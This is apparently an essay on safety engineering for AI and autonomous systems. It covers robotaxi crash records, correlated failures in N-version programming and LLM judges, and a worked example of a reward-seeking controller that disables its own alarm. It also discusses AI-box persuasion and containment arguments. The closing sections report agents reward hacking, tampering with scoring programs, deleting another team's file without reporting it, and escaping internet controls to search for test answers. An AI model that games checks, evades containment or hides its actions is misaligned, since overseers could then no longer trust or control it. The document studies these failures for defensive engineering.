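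The engineers would call this a systematic fault, because it was present on every A320 that Lufthansa flew under those rules. Harper's defence of the computer covers uneven wheel braking, but not the spoilers, which would have pushed both sets of wheels onto the runway. Leyman did not calculate how often a looser rule would cause other accidents, so he did not show that the A330's rule was safer overall. He had heard informally that Airbus later changed the A320 to shed some lift immediately on touchdown while keeping enough to take off again, which suggests the design could be improved.

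### A floor under the risk

Harper's more general conclusion from Warsaw doesn't depend on the A320 being free of flaws. Let p be the rate of accidents caused by a system's own faults, and q the rate caused by disturbances so large that no decision by the system could prevent an accident. The total is roughly p + q. Better software reduces p, but the total can never fall below q.

He therefore suggested that engineers stop reducing p once it reaches about a tenth of q. For example, if outside disturbances cause one accident in ten million hours, q is 10⁻⁷ and p need only be 10⁻⁸, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Cutting p by another factor of ten, to the aviation target, would reduce the total by only about 8%. Harper doubted that anyone could claim one failure in a billion hours for a machine that made its own decisions in flight.

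The Warsaw case shows that q depends on human choices. A different landing rule, a slower approach or a decision to wait for the storm to pass would each have lowered it. The floor therefore depends on both the design and the rules for using it, and engineers can lower it by tightening the rules or improving the machine.

They also need to know q. Harper proposed to estimate it from historical records of how often disturbances of each size occur, and to compare these with the bounds his stability proofs would supply. He had not started this work. The method suits wind, which meteorologists have measured for a long time and which has an obvious scale. But a machine that steers by camera can go wrong because of things nobody has thought of as disturbances.

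### A shadow four inches wide

Nancy Leveson gave the York list an example from a demonstration of the automated highway system, an American research programme. She was riding in a car on a straight road closed to other traffic when it suddenly turned left and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that a shadow, perhaps four inches wide, had confused the vision system. The passengers asked what would happen in a tunnel or under a bridge, and learned that the team had not tackled that yet. The demonstration also left out most other difficult problems, including merging with human-driven cars. Leveson sat on the committee that later recommended ending the programme.

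Harper compared this with mobile robots of the 1960s and 1970s, which misidentified objects when shadows were long in the early morning and late afternoon. He guessed that the car had failed to update its internal model of the road fast enough, but he didn't know how its software worked and asked Leveson for details.

The organisers had bounded the environment in every way an ordinary driver would care about, with a straight road, no traffic and a person ready to take over, but none of this excluded a narrow shadow. An engineer can write a tailwind limit in knots, and a pilot can check it. To write a similar limit for the vision system, the engineer would need to know which patterns of light confuse it, and the team evidently discovered the problem with the shadow when the vehicle drove over it.

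### The robotaxi record

Harper advised engineers to keep prototypes well away from the public and to think very carefully before trying self-driving cars on public roads. The industry put them on public roads anyway. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

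Waymo did that analysis itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The comparison was difficult because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and crash reporting works differently for human drivers, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. The researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes as duplicates, events off public roads or not real crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo was the only major operator to volunteer its driverless mileage, so nobody could make the same comparison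 for its competitors.

The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin it was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The Austin result may rest on little driving, since Waymo had driven only 21 million miles there even by mid-2026. Still, a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence about a city where Waymo has not yet driven.

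The same is true of a new type of road. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they did not add to its count of injury crashes. California acted on the hazard before it caused harm, as a safety engineer would.

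This record is evidence against refusing the work. The York advice was to withdraw from such a project because a car in traffic often has no safe way to stop. If Waymo's figures are right, and people had driven those miles instead, withdrawing would have led to hundreds more injury crashes. But Waymo obtained most of this evidence by carrying passengers on public streets, so no authority could have had the same evidence before the first ride.

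Waymo's record is also much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the American rate at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about three fatal accidents in the distance Waymo covered, which is too few for a precise comparison. By Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic, showing a rate ten times lower would take billions of miles. Even a tenfold improvement might not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought it "nowhere near good enough" because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster.

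Engineers who favour restrictions can find more support in the episode. Waymo's cars stayed in service on city streets, where they had a long record, and lost permission to use the roads where they had shown a new problem. However, Waymo had already paused its freeway rides once that year. Even after hundreds of millions of miles of driving, it had opened freeway service before its cars could handle construction closures, which are common there.

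### A system without operating limits

Futurists could reply that a robotaxi is an easy case, since it has one job and its owner decides where it goes. In about 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, argued that AGI would have no such limits. It compared AGI with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers could not predict its moves but knew that it would only ever face chess positions. An AGI would pursue its goals as consistently as Deep Blue did, but across a very wide range of real situations.

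MIRI added that a general system is valuable because it can do jobs its makers never listed, so users would have reason to employ it in "an increasingly wide range of environments". Engineers would struggle to write requirements for it or to build a test environment that resembled the places where it would work. MIRI described the system's domain of action as "potentially unlimited" and thought that any limits might be impossible to predict. It concluded that such a system would need goals that were safe in any situation.

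MIRI drew on work from the York engineers' field, though it was not answering them. It cited Rushby and quoted Hinchman and colleagues (2012), who warned in a paper on military aircraft that full testing of autonomous systems was becoming impossible. The same paper quoted a 2010 US Air Force report, which said that a lack of suitable checking methods was preventing all but fairly low levels of autonomy from being certified. The futurists and at least some engineers therefore agreed that testing was difficult, but they differed over what to do about it.

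MIRI's conclusion depends heavily on the claim about users. A machine capable of many jobs still has a bounded environment if someone can confine it to one of them. Experience with general-purpose language models has supported MIRI's view so far, since people use the same model to write software and to ask about their symptoms. But this shows that people want wide use, and an authority can refuse to allow it, just as airlines may not land in tailwinds above a set limit, though they would presumably like to.

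### Certifying a use

Engineers answer that a safety case should cover a stated use in a stated setting, as it always has, and leave out the machine's other abilities. A hospital that uses a language model only to sort appointment requests needs evidence only about how well it sorts them. For vehicles, engineers call the setting an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. Bloomfield and Rushby propose smaller "micro-ODDs" as one way to rely less on the AI that perceives the surroundings.

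Aviation already varies its demands, based partly on where an aircraft flies and whom it carries. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a later version of the guidance on aircraft systems, has a section on operational and environmental conditions, followed by one on how to justify assumptions.

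Car engineers also have a name for Harper's problem, "safety of the intended functionality," which concerns the harm a vehicle can do while working as designed, such as by misreading a shadow. Since past experience is a poor guide to a new kind of machine, engineers look for these hazards with prototypes and simulations. Bloomfield and Rushby say these experiments are often massive but still incomplete. Some critics want to supplement them with formal methods.

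Bloomfield and Rushby write that assumptions about the environment are "often the most difficult and fault-prone aspects" of engineering a system, even without AI. AI makes it harder to say where the system ends, because people come to rely on it in ways its designers did not expect. Jatho and colleagues, whom they cite, applied Leveson's method of hazard analysis to two uses of machine learning, the monitoring of prescription drugs and face recognition in criminal justice. Although both uses were narrow, they found social hazards in each that nobody had recognised before.

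For AGI that might threaten human survival, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that society might require a failure rate of around 10⁻¹², a thousand times stricter than the aviation target. They call all such figures speculative. Regulators derived the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ from an accident record, and they had pilots to handle whatever the record did not cover. Restricting the use of an AGI would reduce the need for such a record, but only if somebody could enforce the restriction. California could enforce restrictions on Waymo because it controls the freeways and can see the cars. A regulator would find it much harder to stop people from using a general-purpose program for new tasks on their own computers.

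## Whether faults are random and independent

Restricting where people use a machine does nothing about the faults inside it. Drexler proposed to guard against those largely through redundancy, as in his example of a bridge with spare cables. A few spares can make a bridge much safer, provided the cables break independently. At about the same time, safety engineers were finding that computer programs do not fail independently, and recent experiments have found the same of AI models.

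### Drexler's bridge

The bridge needs five cables. Each one breaks about once a year, and replacing it takes a day. According to the online edition of *Engines of Creation*, the mathematics in this passage contains an error, but the calculation is easy to redo. Give each cable one chance in 365 of breaking on any day, and assume that workers replace every broken cable overnight. A bridge with exactly five cables falls at the first break, after about ten weeks. With six, it falls only if two break on the same day. Six cables make 15 pairs, so the daily chance is about

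15 × (1/365)² ≈ 1 in 8,900

and the bridge lasts about 24 years. With ten cables, six must break on the same day, and there are 210 ways to choose six from ten:

210 × (1/365)⁶ ≈ 1 in 11 trillion

The four additional cables extend that bridge's life more than a billionfold, to about 30 billion years, roughly twice the age of the universe.

Now suppose that one break in a hundred comes from a shared event, such as an earthquake, that snaps every cable at once. Since each cable breaks about once a year, such an event happens about once a century. The six-cable bridge now lasts about 20 years instead of 24, but the ten-cable bridge lasts about 100 years instead of 30 billion. A bridge with a thousand cables would also last about 100 years.

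Engineers call this the beta-factor model. If each part fails at a rate λ, and a fraction β of its failures come from causes that defeat every part together, then

system failure rate ≈ βλ + rate of independent coincidences

Spares make coincidences rarer but don't change βλ. For the bridge, βλ is 0.01 × 1, or one collapse per century. Once there are a few spares, the only way to make the bridge last much longer is to reduce β, perhaps by anchoring the cables separately. The model is crude, because a real shared cause might break only three cables out of ten. Shared failures are also often so rare that engineers have to estimate β by judgement. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for two channels has the same form, and their fixed allowance of 10⁻⁵ for a common cause makes up nearly all of the total.

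### Programs that vote

Spare copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so Drexler proposed having separately written versions vote on each answer. The idea came from fault-tolerance research at UCLA, where Algirdas Avizienis and his students called it N-version programming. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

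Avizienis thought voting among separately written versions of a program might make software more reliable, and also cheaper because each version would need less testing. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as he called it, was that separate programmers would rarely make matching errors. Industry had already begun to use pairs of programs. Swedish State Railways ran two in its signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

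John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether such programs fail independently. They first presented their results in 1985, a year before Drexler's book, so they were not answering him. Leveson later took part in the York debate.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program, for a simple antimissile system, had to read radar echoes, apply 15 conditions, such as whether some of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different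 set so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted 28th program. Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. To find how often they should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate

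P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs failed independently, we would expect about 127 shared failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

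Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The specification had been corrected after an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson did not think it had caused any of the shared mistakes. Differences between the students' two universities did not explain the mistakes either, because each shared mistake that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both.

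Voting still helped a great deal. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed only about once. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

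### The reply to the critics

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they had chosen, and they did not know whether the result would extend to others. Until there was more evidence, they advised against relying on N-version programming in crucial systems if the reliability analysis assumed independence. They did not say that the method fails or that nobody should use it.

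Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted their critics at length and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis had called the student programmers' work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Joseph thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults the team removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

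Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 screening tests, and that the programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA study that had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a voting system fails when several programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. As far as they could find, the UCLA study had never tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

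The best evidence in this dispute came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Kelly was on the team, and its programmers used methods close to those of the UCLA study. Like Knight and Leveson, the team rejected independence. That weakens the claim that casual methods caused Knight and Leveson's result, although both experiments used students and small programs. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which Lyu later wrote with Cai and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as a debatable topic.

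### Random faults and systematic faults

Safety engineers generally distinguished random faults, such as those caused by wear, from systematic ones. The NASA team's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, begins from this distinction. Failures from physical wear can be independent, which makes redundant hardware much more reliable, but "a similar conclusion is not immediate for software". Drexler accepted part of this too, which is why he wanted design diversity. To extend the case for redundancy to software, he also had to assume that different designs would rarely fail together.

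A systematic fault can produce failures that look random, because nobody knows when the triggering input will arrive. Littlewood and Strigini could therefore estimate a failure rate for a program whose mistakes were all there from the first day. But two programs that receive the same input may both be vulnerable to it. David Eckhardt, who led the NASA team, had worked out the consequences with L. D. Lee. Let θ be the proportion of possible programs that would fail on a given input. Then for two programs written separately,

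chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, the chance of two failing on the same input would be the square of their average failure rate. The actual chance is higher when some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers didn't copy from each other or go to the same university. Suppose that one input in a thousand causes half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures. Each program then fails, on average, on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in four million, but they actually fail together on one in 4,000.

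Hardware can have the same problem. Knight and Leveson mentioned an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that the software failures in modern aircraft have come from requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and that no accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor failed. Programs that vote would not have caught this omission if they had all been written from the same requirements.

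### Flaws that a search can find

The futurists added that an optimising system encounters flaws through search as well as by chance. It looks for options that score well, and an option may score well because of an error in the scoring. Yampolskiy and Fox's worry about loopholes and Tegmark and Omohundro's worry about unproven safety properties both assume this kind of search.

Suppose a program designs bridges and a checker wrongly approves one unsafe design in a million. If an engineer submits one unsafe design, the checker will almost certainly reject it. If the program tries ten million unsafe designs, the checker will approve about ten of them. Most of the approved designs will then be unsafe if the program finds fewer than ten safe ones that meet the customer's price. This can happen even if the program has no intention of evading the checker and no representation of it. The more thoroughly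 the program searches, the less reliable the checker's average error rate is as a guide to the designs that people will build.

Safety engineers make a similar allowance for human attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "design basis threats", which specify the hostile actions that a system must withstand, because an attacker can choose the worst moment or input. The futurists apply this security reasoning to the machine itself. The importance of their claim depends on how widely the machine searches and whether it can reach flawed options. For example, a press controller that can only hold or release a ram has little to search through.

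The same selection happens when an AI system returns only answers that have passed a series of checks. Han (2026) points out in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that the errors left after several checks are the ones the checker is least likely to catch, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. In one of Han's examples, half of the original answers are wrong and each check catches 70% of errors on average. If the checks were independent, 99.9994% of the answers that passed ten of them would be correct. With a moderate correlation between checks, only 98.2% would be correct, which makes the share of wrong answers about 3,000 times higher.

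If some errors fool every checker, there is also a ceiling. Let p be the share of answers that are right to begin with, and s the share of errors that always pass. If the checkers never reject a right answer, then however many there are, the share of accepted answers that are right cannot exceed

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)s)

If half the answers are right and one error in twenty is undetectable, the limit is about 95%. The bridge's 100-year limit works the same way. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but shared blind spots are easy to find in real models.

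### When one AI model checks another

Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers, review code and label training data for other models. They often choose a checker from a different company, hoping it will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

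Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, graded with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

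More recent models have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges were wrong about which of two responses was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

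10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, so a panel of such judges, however large, would be equivalent to fewer than five. Three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same formula, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make all the judges that answered correctly appear to err together.

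The majority vote of those three was still right on 93.3% of the questions, compared with 60.3% for the ten open judges, counting ties as wrong. The formula measures how much evidence the judges' agreement adds, and an accurate judge can be more useful than several inaccurate ones whose errors are independent.

Programming experiments allow a closer comparison with the 1986 experiment. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference.

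In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They generated 69 programs using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the screening.

| | Knight and Leveson (1986) | Ron and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
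| Random tests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Shared failures expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The AI programs were individually more reliable than the students' programs, but groups of three AI programs failed about three times as often as groups of three student programs. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification asked about the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in several companies' tools.

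Ron and colleagues consider the fall from 387 to 131 strong evidence that voting is worthwhile. But much of that fall came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Both experiments also used the same small problem, so they do not show that people's mistakes are generally more varied than those of AI agents.

A model may be especially bad at checking its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. They were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was. Having another company's model check the work should therefore help, but the panel of three shows that this doesn't make the errors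 independent.

Having one AI check another can still be useful, but these results mean that a second model's approval should count for less than its accuracy suggests, and that a tenth approval may add almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly conclude that diversity in general probably makes a system considerably safer, but that it is very hard to show by how much in a particular case. Drexler's hope that the parts of an AI could check one another faces the same objection if developers train those parts on similar data.

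A check of a different kind is usually more useful than another check of the same kind. Rushby's program for checking an aircraft's balance does not share the loading planner's planning mistakes, and a test that runs a piece of code may expose an error that several models missed when reading it. Developers can also measure how often their checkers fail together, as Hossain and colleagues did, but they need correct answers to compare with and enough shared failures to count. About 1,100 questions were enough for Hossain and colleagues because their judges were often wrong. For a failure that must not happen more than once in a billion hours, developers would face the same testing problem that Butler and Finelli found with voting programs.

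## Whether the system can act against its own safeguards

Adding an alarm to a program does not make its mistakes worse. The student programs that Knight and Leveson tested failed on certain radar echoes whether or not another program was checking them. Interlock designers rely on this when they ask how a controller might fail and assume that the failure is unrelated to the interlock.

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions, including actions its designers did not foresee. It may gain something by switching a safeguard off, so designers can't safely assume that it will leave its safeguards on. Some futurists concluded that engineering needed a new foundation. Other futurists and many engineers thought that existing methods were adequate or that nobody had to build such agents.

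### A stuck valve and a disabled alarm

Suppose a chemical reactor normally runs at a pressure of 9 bar. At 10 bar an alarm trips and cuts the feed. If the pressure still reaches 12 bar, a spring-loaded relief valve opens. About once a year comes a surge that would pass 12 bar if the alarm did nothing. The alarm misses one surge in 100, and the valve sticks shut one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the expected number of explosions is

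1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year

An engineer who wants a better figure can test the valve more often or fit a second one.

Suppose a learning program controls the feed and earns a reward for every tonne of product. The reactor makes 100 tonnes a day at 9 bar. It would make 110 at 11 bar, but the alarm cuts the feed at that pressure and output drops to almost nothing. If the program can change the alarm's settings, it earns most by disabling the alarm and running at 11 bar. That is so close to the limit that a surge passes 12 bar about once a day. Only the valve is left to protect the reactor, and it still sticks one time in 100, so the reactor will last about 100 days on average instead of 10,000 years.

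The valve is as reliable as before, but the first calculation no longer applies because its figures for the surges and the alarm came from a plant where the controller could not gain by changing them. The program can learn to change them simply by trying different settings and finding that output rises. A second alarm with adjustable settings would add little, since the program could disable both to gain the same 10 tonnes.

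The designer could instead deduct a penalty of F tonnes whenever an inspector catches the program tampering. If the chance of getting caught is d, tampering still pays as long as

d × F < 10

With a penalty of 50 tonnes and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the program loses an average of 5 tonnes a day to penalties but still gains 5 overall. A penalty of 200 tonnes would make tampering a net loss on average, but it would also make hiding the tampering more valuable. A feed cut-off that no software can reach avoids both problems.

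### A machine that has to want to cooperate

In 2001, Yudkowsky concluded that safeguards on a sufficiently capable AI would work only if the AI agreed to them. Yampolskiy and Fox, who expected a superintelligence to outwit any constraint, later made that agreement a design requirement, writing that "the AI must want to cooperate".

They argued that the reactor's designer has to try to think of every way round the alarm, while the program needs to find only one that the designer missed. As the program improves, the designer is less likely to have thought of everything. Yampolskiy and Fox doubted that even complete physical isolation was possible, because a computer's tiny electrical currents affect the world outside it and a machine cleverer than its makers might find a use for them.

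People are part of most safeguards too, and a machine might persuade them. Yampolskiy and Fox cited a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text conversation with a volunteer, who was confident of keeping it confined but let it out. Yudkowsky repeated the result with a second volunteer but kept both conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them.

The argument is weaker when intelligence does not help a program get past a barrier. A program that can send only one number to a feed pump cannot loosen the spring in a relief valve, however intelligent it is. It might persuade the maintenance staff to loosen the spring, but only if it can talk to them, and Yudkowsky's volunteers had agreed to a long conversation. The dispute is therefore partly about how much access a machine needs to be useful, since a program restricted to one number may be safe but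 not very useful to its owner.

The requirement also means that someone has to check whether the machine really wants to cooperate or is only pretending, which is one reason its proponents hoped for proof. If the goals are right, however, the machine's agency becomes an advantage, because the machine, unlike a relief valve, will itself work to preserve them.

### Engineers who expect resistance

Safety engineers had long dealt with people who defeat safeguards. Press operators sometimes tape down a guard switch because the guard slows them and they are paid for output, much as the reactor program is rewarded for output. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, therefore tells designers to consider why someone might defeat an interlock, and to reduce both the motive and the opportunity.

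Security engineers start by assuming an intelligent opponent. A bank, for example, assumes some of its clerks will steal, so it requires one clerk to enter a large payment and another to approve it, gives each only the access the job needs, and keeps records that neither can alter. The bank does not have to know which clerk is dishonest, or why.

In 2004, Nancy Leveson gave safety engineers a more general theory, an accident model called STAMP. It treats safety as a problem of control, with component reliability as only one part. The analyst first states constraints, such as "the pressure must stay below 12 bar", and then maps everyone and everything that should enforce them, from the feed controller to the plant manager and the regulator. Each controller acts on a model of the process below it, which feedback keeps up to date. An accident occurs when the controllers' combined actions fail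 to enforce a constraint. This can happen even when every part works as designed, because a controller's model is wrong or feedback doesn't arrive.

In the model's hazard analysis, the analyst asks when each control action would be hazardous to give, to withhold, to give too early or too late, or to stop too soon. For the reactor, withholding the command to cut the feed is hazardous above 10 bar. One possible cause is that the feed controller can change the alarm's settings. This is a hazard whether the controller is a program or a tired operator, so the analyst would find it without having to decide what the program "wants". The analyst would also notice that management rewards high pressure and penalises nothing. Leveson drew on work by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who described how organisations drift towards danger under pressure to cut costs and effort.

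The futurists have a reply to Leveson, although she was not addressing them. A bank's controls work partly because clerks fear prison and have trouble recruiting accomplices. Punishment would not deter a machine more powerful than the state, and a thousand copies of one program might cooperate far more readily than a thousand clerks. An analyst can also block only the ways around a safeguard that somebody has thought of. Engineers could answer that no existing machine is more powerful than a state, and that a method that works up to some level of ability is worth using until machines reach that level.

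### Leaving the agent out

Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone had to build the agent. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) responded mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The report grew out of a talk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in December 2014. Anders Sandberg, who had discussed neural networks in aircraft on the Extropians list in 2000, suggested that Drexler write it up. Drexler had already outlined the ideas around 1990 to Marvin Minsky, who remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers as a subgoal.

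Drexler assumed a difficult case in which AI systems can already improve themselves without limit, nobody understands their inner workings, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use them. He proposed having one of these systems rewrite another to be as small as possible while still able to learn, with size measured by minimum description length (MDL).

Facts take up space, and a good learner can manage without them. Infants can learn any language without knowing a word of it at birth. Compression should therefore strip out vocabulary, chemistry and history. It should also strip out any detailed plan for acting on the world, because such a plan depends on facts about the world. Engineers would teach copies of the nearly empty learner only what each job needs. A copy that designs hypersonic aircraft would learn aerodynamics but not language or politics. After each task, engineers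 could restore each copy to a saved state so that it did not accumulate knowledge.

A reactor program built this way would recommend a feed schedule and then stop. It could not plan to disable an alarm it had no information about, and it would have no access to the settings. This resembles the York engineers' advice to isolate the AI, except that Drexler would limit the system's information as well as its access.

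A hostile system might hide a plan inside parts it needs for learning. Drexler replied that the compressing AI could build simpler parts to do the same work, and that "needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded". This works only if the compressing AI is not hostile either. He assumed that AI would be able to improve itself before it developed dangerous agency, or that engineers could return to an earlier, harmless version and develop it differently. He also warned that people could combine safe specialists into a risky system, so someone has to examine the whole as well as the parts.

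The main practical objection to Drexler's design is that customers want agents. A plant owner may pay more for a program that runs the reactor than for one that gives advice, and by 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that worked for hours with little supervision. The models underlying these agents had learned from enormous collections of human writing, which made them nearly the opposite of Drexler's empty learner. This doesn't show that his design would fail, but the design can protect people only if developers use it, and competition gave them reasons not to.

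### Cheating and escapes

Those agents have provided the first substantial evidence on whether AI systems work against checks on their behaviour. The most common way they do this is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the test of success but defeats the purpose of the task.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. Agents also cheated by tampering with the program that scored their work, which is similar to disabling the reactor's alarm.

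Even the lowest of these rates, one run in 125, is far too high for any component that could reach a safety alarm. But these are not accident rates, because every scenario must offer a way to cheat and everyday work may not. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, according to Gray Swan. Such large differences within one company are more informative than the rates themselves, because they suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, even if they have not eliminated it.

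The British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). CyberScoop reported that when a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, they called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that training methods were responsible. This counts against a simple version of the futurists' argument, that machines resist control more as they become more intelligent, although a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats.

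In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to look for answers to the tests. Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

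Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the required answer but continued their intrusions because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra intrusions did not raise their scores.

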